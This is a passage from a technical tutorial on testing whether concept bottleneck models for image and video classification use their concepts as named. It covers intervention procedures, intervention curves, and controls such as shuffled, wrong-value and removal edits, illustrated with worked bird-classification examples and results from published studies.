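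The percentile rule can move a logit in the wrong direction. Suppose the 95th percentile for "yellow belly" is 2.5 and the encoder gives a very yellow bird a logit of 3.5. Confirming that the belly is yellow then lowers the logit by 1, which counts as evidence against a yellow belly. Vandenhirtz and colleagues identify this problem, and their method searches for the value that makes the annotated concept most likely while moving the logit only in the correct direction and within a region that is plausible under the model. In an ordinary CBM, a tester can get part of the benefit by leaving a logit alone if it is already more extreme than the percentile.

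Rare concepts cause a different problem. Some of the 112 bird attributes occur in as few as ten of the 200 species, or about 5% of the photographs. Even if the encoder ranks those photographs correctly, the 95th percentile is close to the boundary between birds with the attribute and birds without it, so the value the tester writes for "present" is ambiguous. The tester can avoid this by using a typical logit from training images that have the attribute.

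Another option is to choose a small probability ε and convert ε and 1 − ε to logits, as Hoffmann and colleagues do for their stochastic models. With ε = 0.01, the logits are about ±4.6; with ε = 0.001, they are about ±6.9. A linear head's score changes in proportion to the change in the logit, so the smaller ε can make the same concept look considerably more influential. Anyone reporting an effect on logits should state the value they used and try at least one other.

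*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a method that adds a positive offset to the value of each concept labelled as present, rather than replacing the value. It then re-normalises the concept values and reruns the classification. This suits concept values that are similarity scores with no obvious "present" level. The drawback for a test is that re-normalising also changes values the tester meant to leave alone.

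Partial edits create mixtures of exact and graded values. In the goldfinch example, the head might receive 1, 0.8 and 0 after two corrections, although it was trained on only graded values or only exact ones. *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* gives an idea of how much this can reduce accuracy. The model has separate heads for the first 16 concepts, the first 32 and so on. With 16 values corrected, the 16-concept head reached 88.71% accuracy and the head for all 112 concepts reached 83.03%. With 32 corrected, the 32-concept head reached 98.46% and the full head 91.92%. The paper attributes the difference to the mixture of graded and exact values, although the full head's uncorrected concepts might also explain some of it.

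A tester can avoid mixtures by rounding every concept value to 0 or 1 before starting. An edit then changes the head's input only where the encoder was wrong. Rounding raises the initial class error, but in Shin and colleagues' experiments the increase shrank quickly once they corrected concepts in an informed order.

### Hidden parts and doubtful labels

Many bird photographs don't show all the annotated parts. Koh and colleagues wanted to avoid correcting concepts for parts that are out of view. They write in the main text that they replaced a concept value only if the concept was visible, but in the appendix they write that they set the corrected value of every invisible concept to 0.

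Interventions should skip invisible concepts rather than set them to 0. A black tern whose wings are out of view still has black wings, so setting "black wing" to 0 describes a different bird. Shin and colleagues tested setting invisible concepts to 0 on CUB images for which the encoder had predicted every concept correctly. This should have had no effect, but the error kept rising with each intervention, to more than seven times its starting level.

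The majority-vote labels for CUB can be wrong for a given image. A tester who follows them will set "black underparts" to true for a black tern whose underparts are white. Voted labels also make interventions look more effective. When Shin and colleagues trained and tested without the vote, correcting concepts in random order or by uncertainty increased the class error. Correcting the largest concept errors first reduced it, but only for about the first ten concepts. Shin and colleagues also warn that voted labels bias the model toward treating unusual birds as typical members of their species.

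Skirzyński and colleagues found that 72 of 123 papers on CBMs use CUB. Their alternative is synthetic data, such as images of fictional robots whose type depends on their body parts by a known rule. The tester then knows the true values and can add a chosen amount of annotation noise to measure its effect.

All these experiments simulate a person who always answers correctly. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) reports a study in which real experts and laypeople made the edits, averaging two or three per image. Their edits often made the concept values more accurate, but class accuracy mostly did not improve. Simulated corrections are still the right way to study how a head responds to correct values, but they are weak evidence that a model will do better with a person's help.

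### Recomputing the class

The tester sets all the chosen values at once, leaves the other concept values as the encoder predicted them, and reruns only the head. If the model draws random 0s and 1s from its concept probabilities, the tester should use the same random draws before and after the edit, so that sampling noise isn't mistaken for an effect.

Koh and colleagues note that one cannot cleanly intervene on a single concept in a model with a bypass, because the bypass may also carry information about it. The tester should at least also report the result with the bypass removed. In a network with no concept layer, the tester edits the activations of an ordinary layer instead.

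Skirzyński and colleagues distinguish correcting a concept value from editing the image itself, for example by digitally enhancing the dots on a skin lesion until the encoder detects them. Editing the image tests the encoder and the head together. If the class doesn't change, the tester has to overwrite the concept value directly to find out which of the two is responsible.

### Plotting the intervention curve

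An intervention curve plots class accuracy or error against the number of concepts, or groups of concepts, that the tester has overwritten. The left end, where nothing is overwritten, shows the model's ordinary performance. The right end, where every concept is overwritten, shows how well a strict CBM's head classifies from annotated values alone.

For the goldfinch photograph, correcting the bill first makes the prediction correct after one edit, while correcting concepts in order of uncertainty leaves it wrong until the third. Across all possible orders, the prediction is correct a third of the time after one edit, two thirds after two, and always after three. A smooth curve for a whole test set can therefore hide abrupt changes in individual images.

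If the order of interventions is random, the tester needs to repeat the experiment and average the results. Galliamov and colleagues choose groups uniformly at random and average over five repetitions. They take a steady rise in accuracy as a sign that their models use the concepts and leak little, although accuracy can also rise after interventions for other reasons.

The error that remains after correcting every concept depends heavily on the data. In Shin and colleagues' experiments, it fell to 0% on CUB but stayed at around 29% on SkinCon, because the voted CUB labels are enough to identify the species, whereas the 22 SkinCon concepts do not determine whether a lesion is malignant. In synthetic data, hiding half of the relevant concepts left an error of about 13% after all the others had been corrected, compared with zero when none were hidden. On SkinCon, interventions even increased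 the error of every model whose head had been trained on the encoder's outputs, regardless of the criterion used to select concepts.

Some researchers summarize the curve by the area under it, which Hoffmann and colleagues scale to lie between 0 and 1. On CUB, an ordinary CBM had an unedited accuracy of 67.4% and an area of 0.955, while a stochastic CBM started lower, at 65.5%, but had an area of 0.967. Both areas are close to 1 because accuracy is near its ceiling for most of the 112 corrections, so the first few corrections, the ones a busy user would make, hardly affect the area. *TRACE* reduces this problem by averaging over only the first eight replacements, but printing the curve is better still.

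Skirzyński and colleagues also suggest using the accuracy of an ordinary network with no concept layer as a baseline. A CBM that needs thirty corrections to match that network may be responding properly to its concepts, but the corrections bring little practical benefit.

### Koh and colleagues' experiments

The knee x-ray model predicts severity as a number from 0 to 3. Koh and colleagues corrected each of the ten concepts separately on held-out validation images and ranked them by how much this improved the severity prediction. They then used the same order for every test image, correcting the top-ranked concept, then the top two, and so on.

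Without interventions, the root-mean-square error was 0.435 for the independently trained model and 0.418 for the sequential and joint models. Correcting two concepts reduced the error to about 0.3. With all ten concepts corrected, the independent model was the most accurate of the three, as one would expect given that its head was trained on annotated values.

The effect of an intervention also depends on how the model is trained and designed. In a joint model with the concept loss weighted at λ = 0.01 instead of 1, replacing its predicted concept values with the true ones slightly increased the error, because the predicted values no longer closely matched the concepts they were named after. Interventions helped less in a model with a linear head instead of the three-layer network, even though class and concept accuracy before the edits were similar. Koh and colleagues say they don't know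 why. They conclude that these two accuracies are not enough to predict how well a model will respond to interventions.

For the x-ray labels, radiologists assessed concepts other than joint space narrowing only in patients who had osteoarthritis in at least one knee at some point. The dataset's users filled in zeros for everyone else, so the "true value" used in an intervention is a plausible assumption for many healthy knees.

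Koh and colleagues corrected groups of concepts on CUB in random order because they had also retrained the models on the validation images, which left no separate data for ranking the groups. They set the corrected concepts to exactly 0 or 1 in the independent model, and to the 5th or 95th percentile of the concept logits in the sequential and joint models. Accuracy improved substantially, but only after they had corrected several groups, probably because many of the random corrections were irrelevant to the bird being classified.

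The independent model again gained most. Koh and colleagues suspected that the percentiles partly caused the others' weaker response, so they trained a joint model whose head takes probabilities as input. Interventions worked better on this model than on the ordinary joint one, even though its error before intervention was higher. The comparison supports their suspicion but does not isolate the effect of the percentile rule, because the two models also learned different concept values and heads. A tester who finds a weak response in a logit model should try setting the concepts to other values before attributing it to the concept-to-class mapping.

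### Intervenability

Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, turn the effect of interventions into a single quantity, called intervenability. It is the expected task loss before an edit minus the expected task loss after it:

E[ L_Y(f(ĉ), y) − L_Y(f(c′), y) ].

Here c′ is the edited list of concept values. The average is over the inputs and a distribution π of edits. A positive value means the edits help on average, and a negative value means they do harm.

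The distribution π specifies which concepts the tester picks, how many, and what values they write. It may depend on the image, the predicted concepts, the true concepts, the predicted class or the true class, so the same model can have very different intervenabilities under different choices of π. For the goldfinch photograph, a softmax over the two scores gives the goldfinch a probability of about 20%, and the cross-entropy loss is 1.62. The table shows the results of five rules for writing in true values.

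| Rule for choosing the edit | Average loss after edit | Fall in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Always the black crown | 1.54 | 0.08 |
| Always the yellow belly | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Always the hooked bill | 0.11 | 1.52 |
| One of the three at random | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| All three together | 0.03 | 1.59 |

The head is the same in every row. A published intervenability is meaningful only together with its rule, and a comparison between two models is fair only if both were edited by the same rule. In the second row, correcting the belly halves the loss but the model still predicts a shrike, so the choice of loss or accuracy also matters.

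Low intervenability is not necessarily a defect. Laguna and colleagues point out that if a model's representation already matches the true concepts almost perfectly, supplying the true values can't reduce the loss much. If the encoder had output 1, 1 and 0 for the goldfinch, every rule in the table would give zero, even though the head would be using the concepts as their names imply. They add that training a network without concept labels does not push it to rely on concepts that don't help predict the class.

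The formula also allows incorrect edits. If π replaces one concept's value with noise, the loss usually rises, and Laguna and colleagues note that the size of the rise measures how much the head relies on that concept. This works even when the encoder's predictions are perfect, so that replacing them with the true values would change nothing.

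## Controls: wrong values, shuffled concepts and removed concepts

When a tester writes true concept values into a CBM and its accuracy rises, the head may still not use the concepts as their names imply, because the edit changed several things at once. It gave the head correct information about the concepts. It also gave the head different numbers, often more extreme than the encoder's own, which can alter the class scores whatever the concepts mean. And because the tester took the values from annotations, any information about the class in those annotations also entered the model.

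The rise in accuracy is still some evidence that the names aren't arbitrary, since true values would often lower accuracy if they were. But the tester needs to compare the rise with the effect of a control, an edit that differs in only one respect, such as which slot receives the value or whether the value is true. If the control raises accuracy just as much, that difference doesn't explain the rise.

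Controls can also check that the test itself works. One is an edit that should have no effect. Shin and colleagues, for example, edited images whose concepts the encoder had already predicted correctly. Another is a model that should fail, such as Koh and colleagues' joint model with a very low weight on the concept loss. If substituting true concept values had improved that model as much as the others, the test could not have distinguished a good concept layer from a bad one.

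### Shuffled concepts

To shuffle the concepts, a tester draws a random permutation of the k slots and writes each value into the slot that the permutation assigns it. The model, the images, and the number and size of the edits stay the same, and only the match between names and slots changes. If correct edits help and shuffled ones don't, the benefit depends on which concept receives which value. If both help equally, the head is responding to the size or number of the edits. If neither has an effect, the encoder may already have been right or the head may ignore these values, and the tester needs another control to tell which.

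In the goldfinch example, writing 0 for "hooked bill" changed the prediction from shrike to goldfinch. If the tester writes 0 into the "black crown" slot instead, the goldfinch score becomes 1.2 + 0 − 1.35 = −0.15 and the shrike score becomes −0.6 + 0 + 2.25 = 1.65. The model still predicts a shrike, and the shrike's lead grows from 1.40 to 1.80. The same edit fails in the wrong slot, so the earlier success did depend on the slot named "hooked bill".

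*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* runs this control on two full test sets. Its model computes concept values for each image and each class name. A class's score is the sum of the five largest products of an image value and the corresponding text value, after normalisation. The main edit adds a multiple of δ, the 90th percentile of the positive concept values, to the image value of every concept labelled as present. The shuffled version adds the same offsets in permuted slots, and its results are averaged over five permutations.

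| Edit | Accuracy, ImageNet | Accuracy, CUB |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.74% | 76.46% |
| Add 0.5δ, correct slots | 87.06% | 83.16% |
| Add 0.5δ, shuffled slots | 81.08% | 53.54% |
| Add δ, correct slots | 84.69% | 77.22% |
| Add 2δ, correct slots | 77.26% | 71.74% |
| Set all unlabelled concepts to 0 | 50.73% | 52.50% |
| Replace all values with binary labels | 49.41% | 58.64% |

The correct edits raised accuracy on both datasets and the shuffled ones did not, so the gain depends on the match between names and slots. The gap between correct and shuffled edits is about 6.0 points on ImageNet and 29.6 on CUB. Relative to the unedited baseline, only 6.7 points of the CUB gap are improvement, and the other 22.9 are damage from the shuffled edit. On ImageNet, the shuffled edit lowered accuracy by less than one point. One likely reason for the difference is that the ImageNet model has 4,751 concepts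 and the CUB model only 370, so on CUB a misplaced offset is more likely to change a concept that matters for a rival class.

The size of the edit matters almost as much as its placement. Adding 2δ in the correct slots lowered accuracy on both datasets, so a tester who tried only that size would have concluded that true concepts reduce accuracy. The study reports its shuffled comparison for 0.5δ, the size that worked best on these test images. Repeating the comparison at every size would show whether correct placement still helps when the edit is too large.

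Replacing all the values with binary labels worked badly, even though this is the most literal way to correct them. On ImageNet it corrected 45.7% of the wrong predictions, compared with 41.1% for the 0.5δ offset, but it also spoiled 49.8% of the correct predictions, compared with 2.7% for the offset. The paper argues that this doesn't show that the concepts are meaningless, because binary replacement discards the size of each value, gives the classifier unfamiliar inputs and treats every concept that the automatic labelling missed as absent. This is reasonable, but it means that the offset's success depends on keeping most of the encoder's output, including any leakage in it.

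The concept labels may also reveal the true class. An object detector labels the training images, and for each image it looks only for concepts that a language model listed for the image's true class. If the researchers labelled the test images in the same way, the correct edit offsets only concepts on the true class's list. Shuffling can't separate the effect of this class information from the effect of the concepts themselves. A slot named "orange fins" that responded to anything typical of goldfish would pass the shuffling test. A stricter control would move the offsets to concepts on the same class's list that the detector did not find in the photograph. If accuracy rose just as much, the edit would be conveying the image's class rather than which concepts are visible in it.

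In a separate test of what the slots respond to, the researchers showed GPT-4o, a vision-language model, groups of images for 60 of the CUB concepts without saying which groups had high concept values. GPT-4o judged that the images matched the concept's name in 66.7% of cases for the high-value groups and 30.8% for random ones. This supports a link between names and images, although the researchers note that a slot could still be responding to a correlated attribute.

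A shuffle can also produce impossible birds, such as one with three wing colours and no bill shape. Accuracy may then fall because the combination is unfamiliar rather than because the names are wrong. When concepts come in groups, a tester can reduce this problem by also running a shuffle that swaps values only within a group, for example by moving the 1 from "yellow belly" to "red belly".

### Wrong values

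In a wrong-value intervention, the tester edits the same concept activation as in a correct intervention but writes a false value. If the head uses the concept as named, writing the true value should improve the prediction whenever the encoder was wrong, and writing the opposite value should make it worse. If neither edit changes the scores, the head doesn't depend on that value. If both edits move the scores in the same direction, something other than the concept's meaning is responsible.

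In the goldfinch example, setting "hooked bill" to the wrong value, 1, gives scores of 0.5 for the goldfinch and 2.3 for the shrike, which increases the shrike's lead by 0.4. Setting it to the correct value, 0, moves the difference between the two scores by 3.6 in the goldfinch's favour. The wrong edit has a much smaller effect only because the encoder's value was already 0.9, close to the wrong value. If the encoder's value had been 0.1, the correct edit would have moved the difference by 0.4 and the wrong edit by 3.6.

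The two movements add up to 4.0 in both cases, which is the difference between the two species' weights for "hooked bill". When the head is linear and the movements are measured in scores rather than accuracy, their total therefore measures how strongly the head uses the concept to separate two classes. The split between the two movements depends on how wrong the encoder was.

In *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, Huang, Lai and Yue (2026) use both kinds of edit to study how a network organises the evidence for its concepts. They sort the filters of one convolutional layer, each of which responds to a visual pattern, into 16 groups with similar activity. Their "concept integrity score" is high if the filters in a group follow the same concept and most of the filters relevant to a concept are in one group. They then train a CBM, called LDCBM, with a penalty that makes filters more alike within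 groups than across them. On CUB, LDCBM scored 0.617 for integrity, compared with 0.500 for an ordinary CBM and 0.362 for a concept embedding model.

On CUB, correct edits improved LDCBM almost as much as they improved the ordinary CBM, and more than they improved the embedding model. When the researchers corrupted all the concepts, LDCBM lost more accuracy than the embedding model. The patterns were similar on AwA2 and CelebA. Huang and colleagues conclude that models with higher integrity respond more strongly to both correct and corrupting edits, and they consider this consistent with those models bypassing the concepts less.

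The comparison with the ordinary CBM fits this less well. LDCBM had the higher integrity score on all three datasets, but its gain from correct edits only approached the CBM's. This may be partly because the CBM started from a lower accuracy (65.3% against 68.7% on CUB) and had more room to improve. Three models, each trained once, are too few to establish a relationship between integrity and responsiveness, and Huang and colleagues describe their evidence as an association from single runs.

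They also consider a rival explanation, that LDCBM responds more because its bottleneck has greater capacity. They reject it on the grounds that wrong edits would not cause a larger drop if the amount of bypassing were unchanged. This doesn't follow. Suppose a model's score for the goldfinch minus its score for the shrike is

s · (contribution of the concepts) + b,

where b comes from a bypass and s scales the concept weights. If s doubles, the correct edit to "hooked bill" moves the difference by 7.2 instead of 3.6, and the wrong edit moves it by 0.8 instead of 0.4. Both responses have doubled, and b is exactly what it was. A stronger response in both directions therefore fits either less bypassing or larger concept weights.

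There are better reasons to doubt the capacity explanation. The penalty adds no units and no new route to the class, so LDCBM's bottleneck is the same size as the ordinary CBM's. The embedding model has a larger bottleneck but responded less. Other work suggests that extra capacity tends to weaken the response to edits. *Concept Embedding Models* (2022) reports that hybrid CBMs, which add unlabelled units beside the concepts, gain accuracy but respond less to interventions. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) compares 20 and 500 such dimensions on a version of CUB with an incomplete concept list. With 500, the model kept its responsiveness when its training objective included interventions.

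So capacity probably doesn't explain LDCBM's result, but larger concept weights could. To separate the effect of larger weights from that of reduced bypassing, a tester could give every photograph the same full set of concept values and measure how much the class scores still vary. The scores might still vary in an embedding model, because its vectors can hold extra class information that a wrong edit leaves in place.

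The result also depends on how the tester corrupts the concepts. Flipping all 112 CUB attributes would switch on several colours for the same wing, and almost any head that uses the values would then fail. A gentler test replaces the values with the complete attribute list of another species, which is a realistic combination. The tester can then check whether the model chooses the other species, as it should.

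If editing a concept barely changes a model's output, the tester should check that the edit reached the head before concluding that the model bypasses the concept. Skirzyński and colleagues found that edits to one model, ProbCBM, mostly did not reach the head. On one version of their robot data, correcting up to one concept per robot raised an ordinary CBM's accuracy from 83.9% to 95.2%, while ProbCBM's stayed at 87.5%. ProbCBM replaces an edited concept with a learned vector for "present" or "absent", and training made these two vectors nearly identical, so switching between them barely changed the head's input. A wrong value would have had just as little effect, so a tester should always record how much the edit changes the head's input.

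### Removing concepts and repairing errors

A removal test sets some concept values to zero and counts how many predictions stay the same. The control removes the same number of concepts, chosen at random. If the concepts that an explanation ranks highest matter most to the prediction, removing them should change more predictions than removing random ones.

*Concepts in Motion* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) reports such tests on MoTIF, a CBM for video. MoTIF cuts a video into short windows and computes each concept's value in a window from the window's similarity to a phrase. It then tracks each concept separately over time and combines the windows' class scores. The table gives the share of predictions on two sets of action videos, Breakfast and HMDB51, that stayed the same after removing one or four items.

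| What they removed | Breakfast, one | Breakfast, four | HMDB51, one | HMDB51, four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most influential concepts, whole video | 49.6% | 2.8% | 60.3% | 14.2% |
| Random concepts, whole video | 97.2% | 90.9% | 97.5% | 92.6% |
| Most influential concepts, single windows | 95.4% | 89.1% | 93.4% | 80.9% |
| Most influential windows, all concepts | 86.6% | 73.2% | 87.5% | 67.4% |
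| Random windows, all concepts | 98.6% | 96.0% | 96.3% | 88.6% |

Removing four concepts overturns almost every prediction on Breakfast. Removing a concept from a single window has a much smaller effect, which Knab and colleagues attribute partly to redundancy over time and partly to the smaller size of the edit. If a bow is visible in five windows and the tester deletes it from one, the model can still detect it in the other four. A weak response to removing a concept from one window therefore doesn't mean that the model ignores the concept.

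Removing random concepts is a weak control, because most concepts in a large list contribute little to any one prediction. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* uses a stricter control, drawing random concepts only from those that contributed positively to the prediction. On ImageNet, removing the top three concepts lowered accuracy from 81.7% to 12.9%, while removing three random contributors lowered it to 47.8%. On CUB, accuracy fell from 76.5% to 7.6% with the top three removed and to 27.2% with three random contributors removed. These gaps are large, but a control made up mostly of irrelevant concepts would make them look much larger.

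The study also tests the reverse, keeping only the top concepts. With three, ImageNet accuracy was 79.2%, compared with 54.9% for three randomly chosen contributing concepts. With five, CUB accuracy matched the unedited model's 76.46%. However, the model uses only five concepts for each class score, which makes the CUB result less impressive, because keeping the predicted class's top five leaves that class's score unchanged and can only remove contributions to other classes' scores.

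Removal tests provide little evidence that concepts are named correctly, even with a strict random control. The ranking of influential concepts depends only on their values and weights, so a head trained on random projections could pass just as easily. Removal can show that an explanation lists the values that the prediction depends on, but it can't show that the value called "bow" has anything to do with bows.

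Repairing errors makes the concept names relevant again. For each dataset, Knab and colleagues took 30 misclassified videos whose true class was among the model's top five guesses, and manually edited concepts to try to correct the prediction. Changing one concept throughout the video repaired 20% of the Breakfast errors and 47% of the HMDB51 errors. Changing up to four repaired 80% and 83%, respectively. Four edits, each limited to a single window, repaired only 20% and 30%.

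In one of their examples, the model classified a video of someone applying lipstick as beard shaving, partly because the person was sitting down and the value for "barber chair" was high. Because the concept had a name, the editor could see what the model had got wrong and set that value to zero, which gave the correct class.

The repair rates are harder to interpret because they can only rise from zero, and an editor who knows the true class can look for edits that favour it. In many cases, deleting the concepts that contribute most to the wrong class would work whatever their names were. A suitable control would make the same number of edits with the names hidden or shuffled. If the named edits repaired 80% of the errors and the control edits 75%, the names would have contributed very little. The tester should also apply the edits to similar videos that the model classified correctly, to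 check whether they cause new errors.

### Keeping or deleting bird concepts

An older experiment comes closer to testing the names themselves. *Discover-then-Name* (Rao, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024) used Waterbirds-100, a dataset built so that every landbird in the training images appears on land and every waterbird on water. The test images also include landbirds on water and waterbirds on land. A model that relies on the background will do well on the familiar combinations and badly on the new ones.

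Their method finds recurring directions in CLIP's image features and names each one with the closest word from a list of 20,000. The researchers then trained a linear head and kept only the five largest weights for each class. The concepts for landbirds were "sparrow", "parrot", "crow", "forest" and "clic", and those for waterbirds were "gull", "ducks", "landing", "beach" and "canoeing". The researchers sorted these by name into bird concepts and others, and ran the model with only one group at a time.

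If the names are right, keeping only the bird concepts should raise accuracy on the new combinations, because the background no longer affects the prediction, while deleting them should lower it, because only the background is left. Accuracy on the familiar combinations should change much less, since bird and background agree there.

| Test images | Unedited | Only bird concepts | No bird concepts |
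|---|---|---|---|
| All | 82.8% | 89.4% | 60.8% |
| Landbirds on water | 71.3% | 86.6% | 28.5% |
| Waterbirds on land | 57.5% | 71.3% | 28.8% |
| Landbirds on land | 98.6% | 96.8% | 95.0% |
| Waterbirds on water | 93.3% | 91.4% | 85.8% |

All of these predictions held. Without the bird concepts, accuracy on both new combinations fell well below the 50% expected from guessing, as it should if the remaining concepts follow the background and the background is misleading. Each edit removed five concepts, either the five bird concepts or the five others, so the number removed cannot explain why one edit helped and the other hurt.

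The experiment still lacks a random control, which would take little compute to add. There are only 252 ways to keep five of the ten concepts, so a tester could run them all and rank the split by name among them. If many splits raised accuracy on the new combinations as much as keeping the bird concepts did, less of the gain could be attributed to choosing concepts by name.

The table also contains evidence that the concept names are only partly right. With only bird concepts left, the model recognised 91.4% of the waterbirds on water but 71.3% of those on land. The head had no concept named after the background, so much of this difference probably comes from "bird" values that also respond to the scene. Rao and colleagues expect this kind of problem because CLIP's learned correlations would carry over into the concepts, and they mention a "plane" concept that is active for an airport terminal.

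### Reading the controls together

Setting a concept to a wrong value can distinguish a head that doesn't use the concept from an encoder that already predicts it correctly, which true values alone can't do. Shuffling the concepts separates the effect of which named concept is edited from the effect of the edit's size. Removing related concepts together reveals evidence that removing them one at a time does not. The table assumes that the edits reached the head and that the tester recorded class scores as well as accuracy.

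| True values | Wrong values | Shuffled concepts | Removal | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help where the encoder was wrong | Hurt | Do not help, or hurt | Hurts the classes that the name would lead one to expect | Used as named |
| Little effect | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect, even for all concepts at once | Bypassed |
| Change the scores | Change them in the same direction | Change them about as much as correct slots | Effect depends on the size of the value, whatever its name | Responsive only to scale |
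| Little effect alone, but help together with related concepts | Little effect alone, but hurt together with related concepts | Do not help, even for several concepts at once | Little effect alone, but hurts together with related concepts | Redundant |

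## When the check gives the wrong answer

A model can produce a false pass by showing the pattern expected when concepts are used as their names imply, including on the controls, even though its "yellow belly" unit does not respond to bellies. This usually happens because of the labels or the training procedure. In a false failure, the head does use the concept as its name implies, but the edit has no effect or does harm for some other reason, usually because of what it destroys or leaves in place.

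### Class-level labels as class codes

Suppose a dataset has four species and two concepts, and every photograph of a species has the same concept labels. The encoder is broken and outputs 0 for both concepts for every photograph. The head has learned from the labels which pair of concept values belongs to which species.

| Species | Yellow belly | Hooked bill | Prediction, no edits | After correcting the belly | After correcting both |
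|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | A | A | A |
| B | 0 | 1 | A | A | B |
| C | 1 | 0 | A | C | C |
| D | 1 | 1 | A | C | D |

With equal numbers of each species, accuracy is 25% with no edits, 50% after one and 100% after two. The intervention curve looks excellent even though the encoder has learned nothing, because the two labels together identify the species, and a tester who writes in both is supplying the species to the head.

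Testing shuffled and wrong values doesn't expose the problem. Putting each value in the other slot gives 50% accuracy, and writing the opposite of both gives 0%. Correct values in the correct slots give clearly higher accuracy because the head has learned the code. But all these results would be the same if somebody had swapped the two column headings before training.

The voted labels in CUB and the class table in AwA2 are codes of this kind, so an end point near 100% on either dataset is no evidence about the encoder. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) provide a reference line. For each set of edited concepts, it gives the accuracy of the best classifier that uses only the values the tester has written in. They approximate this accuracy with a small network trained with the other concepts masked, and treat it as a minimum that a good model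 should reach.

In the four-species example, the line passes through 25%, 50% and 100%, the same accuracies as the broken model. When a curve follows the line, the values the tester wrote in can account for all of its accuracy. Any contribution from the encoder has to show up as accuracy above the line, before the tester has overwritten everything.

The tester can also use labels made for each image. Skirzyński and colleagues trained an ordinary CBM on 25 CUB species using the annotators' original marks for all 312 attributes. Its accuracy was 39.6% without edits, 42.5% after up to ten corrections and 70.6% after correcting everything. Correcting to the true values still helps a lot, but those values no longer reveal the species. The 70.6% is a rough figure because it comes from one training run on about 1,400 images, and errors in the original marks probably lower it.

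### Whether a concept comes from the right part of the image

Class-level labels can also affect what the encoder learns. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) used saliency maps to see which pixels contributed to each CUB concept. For "wing pattern", the maps highlighted the entire bird. For "leg color", none of the three saliency methods highlighted the leg. The models had predicted the concept correctly on all the images chosen for this test. The problem appeared with both joint and independent training.

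An intervention can't detect this, but the saliency maps aren't conclusive either. Margeloiu and colleagues acknowledge that existing saliency methods may be poorly suited to concept bottlenecks, and Adebayo and colleagues showed that some saliency methods fail sanity checks.

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, argue that the fault lies with the labels rather than the CBM design. They made synthetic images, each showing three playing cards. A concept is the presence of a particular card, such as the four of clubs, and the class is the rank of the hand in Three Card Poker. Two versions of the dataset use all 52 cards in many combinations and label each image separately. A third uses class-level labels, with one fixed hand for each of six classes and only 11 different cards.

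The encoders reached over 99.9% concept accuracy on all three versions. On the two varied versions, most concepts had 70% to 80% of their positive relevance on the correct card, compared with a third if it were spread evenly across the cards. On the version with fixed hands, the encoders predicted most concepts from the wrong parts of the image, even though concept accuracy was highest there, at 99.99%.

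The exceptions support the explanation. In the fixed hands, the two of hearts and the four of hearts only appear together, so the encoder can't learn from training which card each name refers to. The four of clubs appears in two different hands, and the encoder located it. Furby and colleagues conclude that concepts need accurate annotations and varied combinations. They say chest x-rays also support their hypothesis, though concept accuracy was only about 75% on the original labels.

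The card experiment shows that the CBM design allows grounding, where a concept value depends on the part of the image its name refers to. The benefit of better labels is less clear for birds, because a yellow belly often merges with a yellow breast, whereas the cards are separate objects in full view.

A tester can check for this risk before training by counting, for each pair of concepts, the images that show one without the other. If there are none, training gives the encoder no signal for distinguishing the two. After training, the tester can cover the named part of the image and, as a control, an equal area elsewhere. A grounded concept value should change much more when the named part is covered. Saralajew and colleagues found this kind of evidence in a covering test, where the scores of concept embedding models barely changed.

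### Models that train on interventions

Some models respond well to edits because they have practised on them. A concept embedding model computes two vectors from the image for each concept, c⁺ for "present" and c⁻ for "absent", and passes the head the mixture

p̂ c⁺ + (1 − p̂) c⁻,

where p̂ is the predicted probability of the concept. An intervention sets p̂ to 1 or 0, which selects one of the two vectors. During training, the procedure replaces each p̂ with the true label at random, with a probability of 0.25 in the implementation of Skirzyński and colleagues. The task loss then rewards the model for classifying correctly after such edits.

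The intervention-aware version from *Learning to Receive Help* makes this an explicit goal. As Singhi, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe it, the prediction loss combines the loss before any edits with the loss after T edits:

(L_before + γᵀ L_after) / (1 + γᵀ), with γ ≥ 1.

The edited prediction therefore counts for at least half of this loss. With γ = 1.1 and ten edits, it counts for about 72%.

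Hoffmann and colleagues also tried training with interventions. At each training step, they edited a fixed number of randomly chosen concepts several times and averaged the loss. The area under the intervention curve rose from 0.968 to 0.970, while training time grew from about 12 minutes to almost four hours.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues provide the clearest sign that training can make a model responsive to interventions. Their model, MixCEM, has a loss term that rewards correct classification from true concept labels. When they kept that term but removed the loss for predicting concepts from the image, the model still responded strongly to interventions.

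Training a model this way is legitimate, and desirable for anyone who wants to be able to correct it. A steep curve then shows that the training achieved its aim, but the unedited model may still rely on something else.

Under one labelling rule for Skirzyński and colleagues' robots, for example, 87.5% of them belong to one class, and the concept detectors are no better than chance on two of the three concepts that determine the class. Supplying the true value of every concept still raised the embedding model's accuracy from 86.4% to 95.9%. The edits gave the model information about those two concepts that it could hardly have been using before.

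It therefore helps to report each concept's detection accuracy next to the effect of editing it. If the encoder can't detect a concept, a large effect shows how the head would use the concept if somebody supplied it. The tester can also train a second copy without random interventions. If the response to edits largely disappears in that copy, it came mainly from training with the interventions.

### Checking a name against pictures

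Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment*, build the check of a unit's name into the model. A segmentation network cuts the image into parts. The model compares each part with a set of learned prototypes, which are small example images, each with its own list of concepts. The part receives the concepts of the prototypes it resembles, and the head predicts the class from the hard values of these concepts.

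A user can print all the prototypes with their concept lists in what Colamonaco and colleagues call a concept alignment table. If a prototype listed under "grey hair" shows a grey wall, the user has found a misnamed concept without running an intervention. They can then relabel the prototype, delete it or add a new one. This corrects the model for every later image, whereas editing one concept value in an ordinary CBM corrects only the current image.

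Two design choices ensure that the pictures accurately show what the prototypes represent. Halfway through training, the procedure replaces each prototype with the closest real image part from the training set. The model also recomputes each prototype's internal representation from its picture, so the representation can't contain information that the picture lacks.

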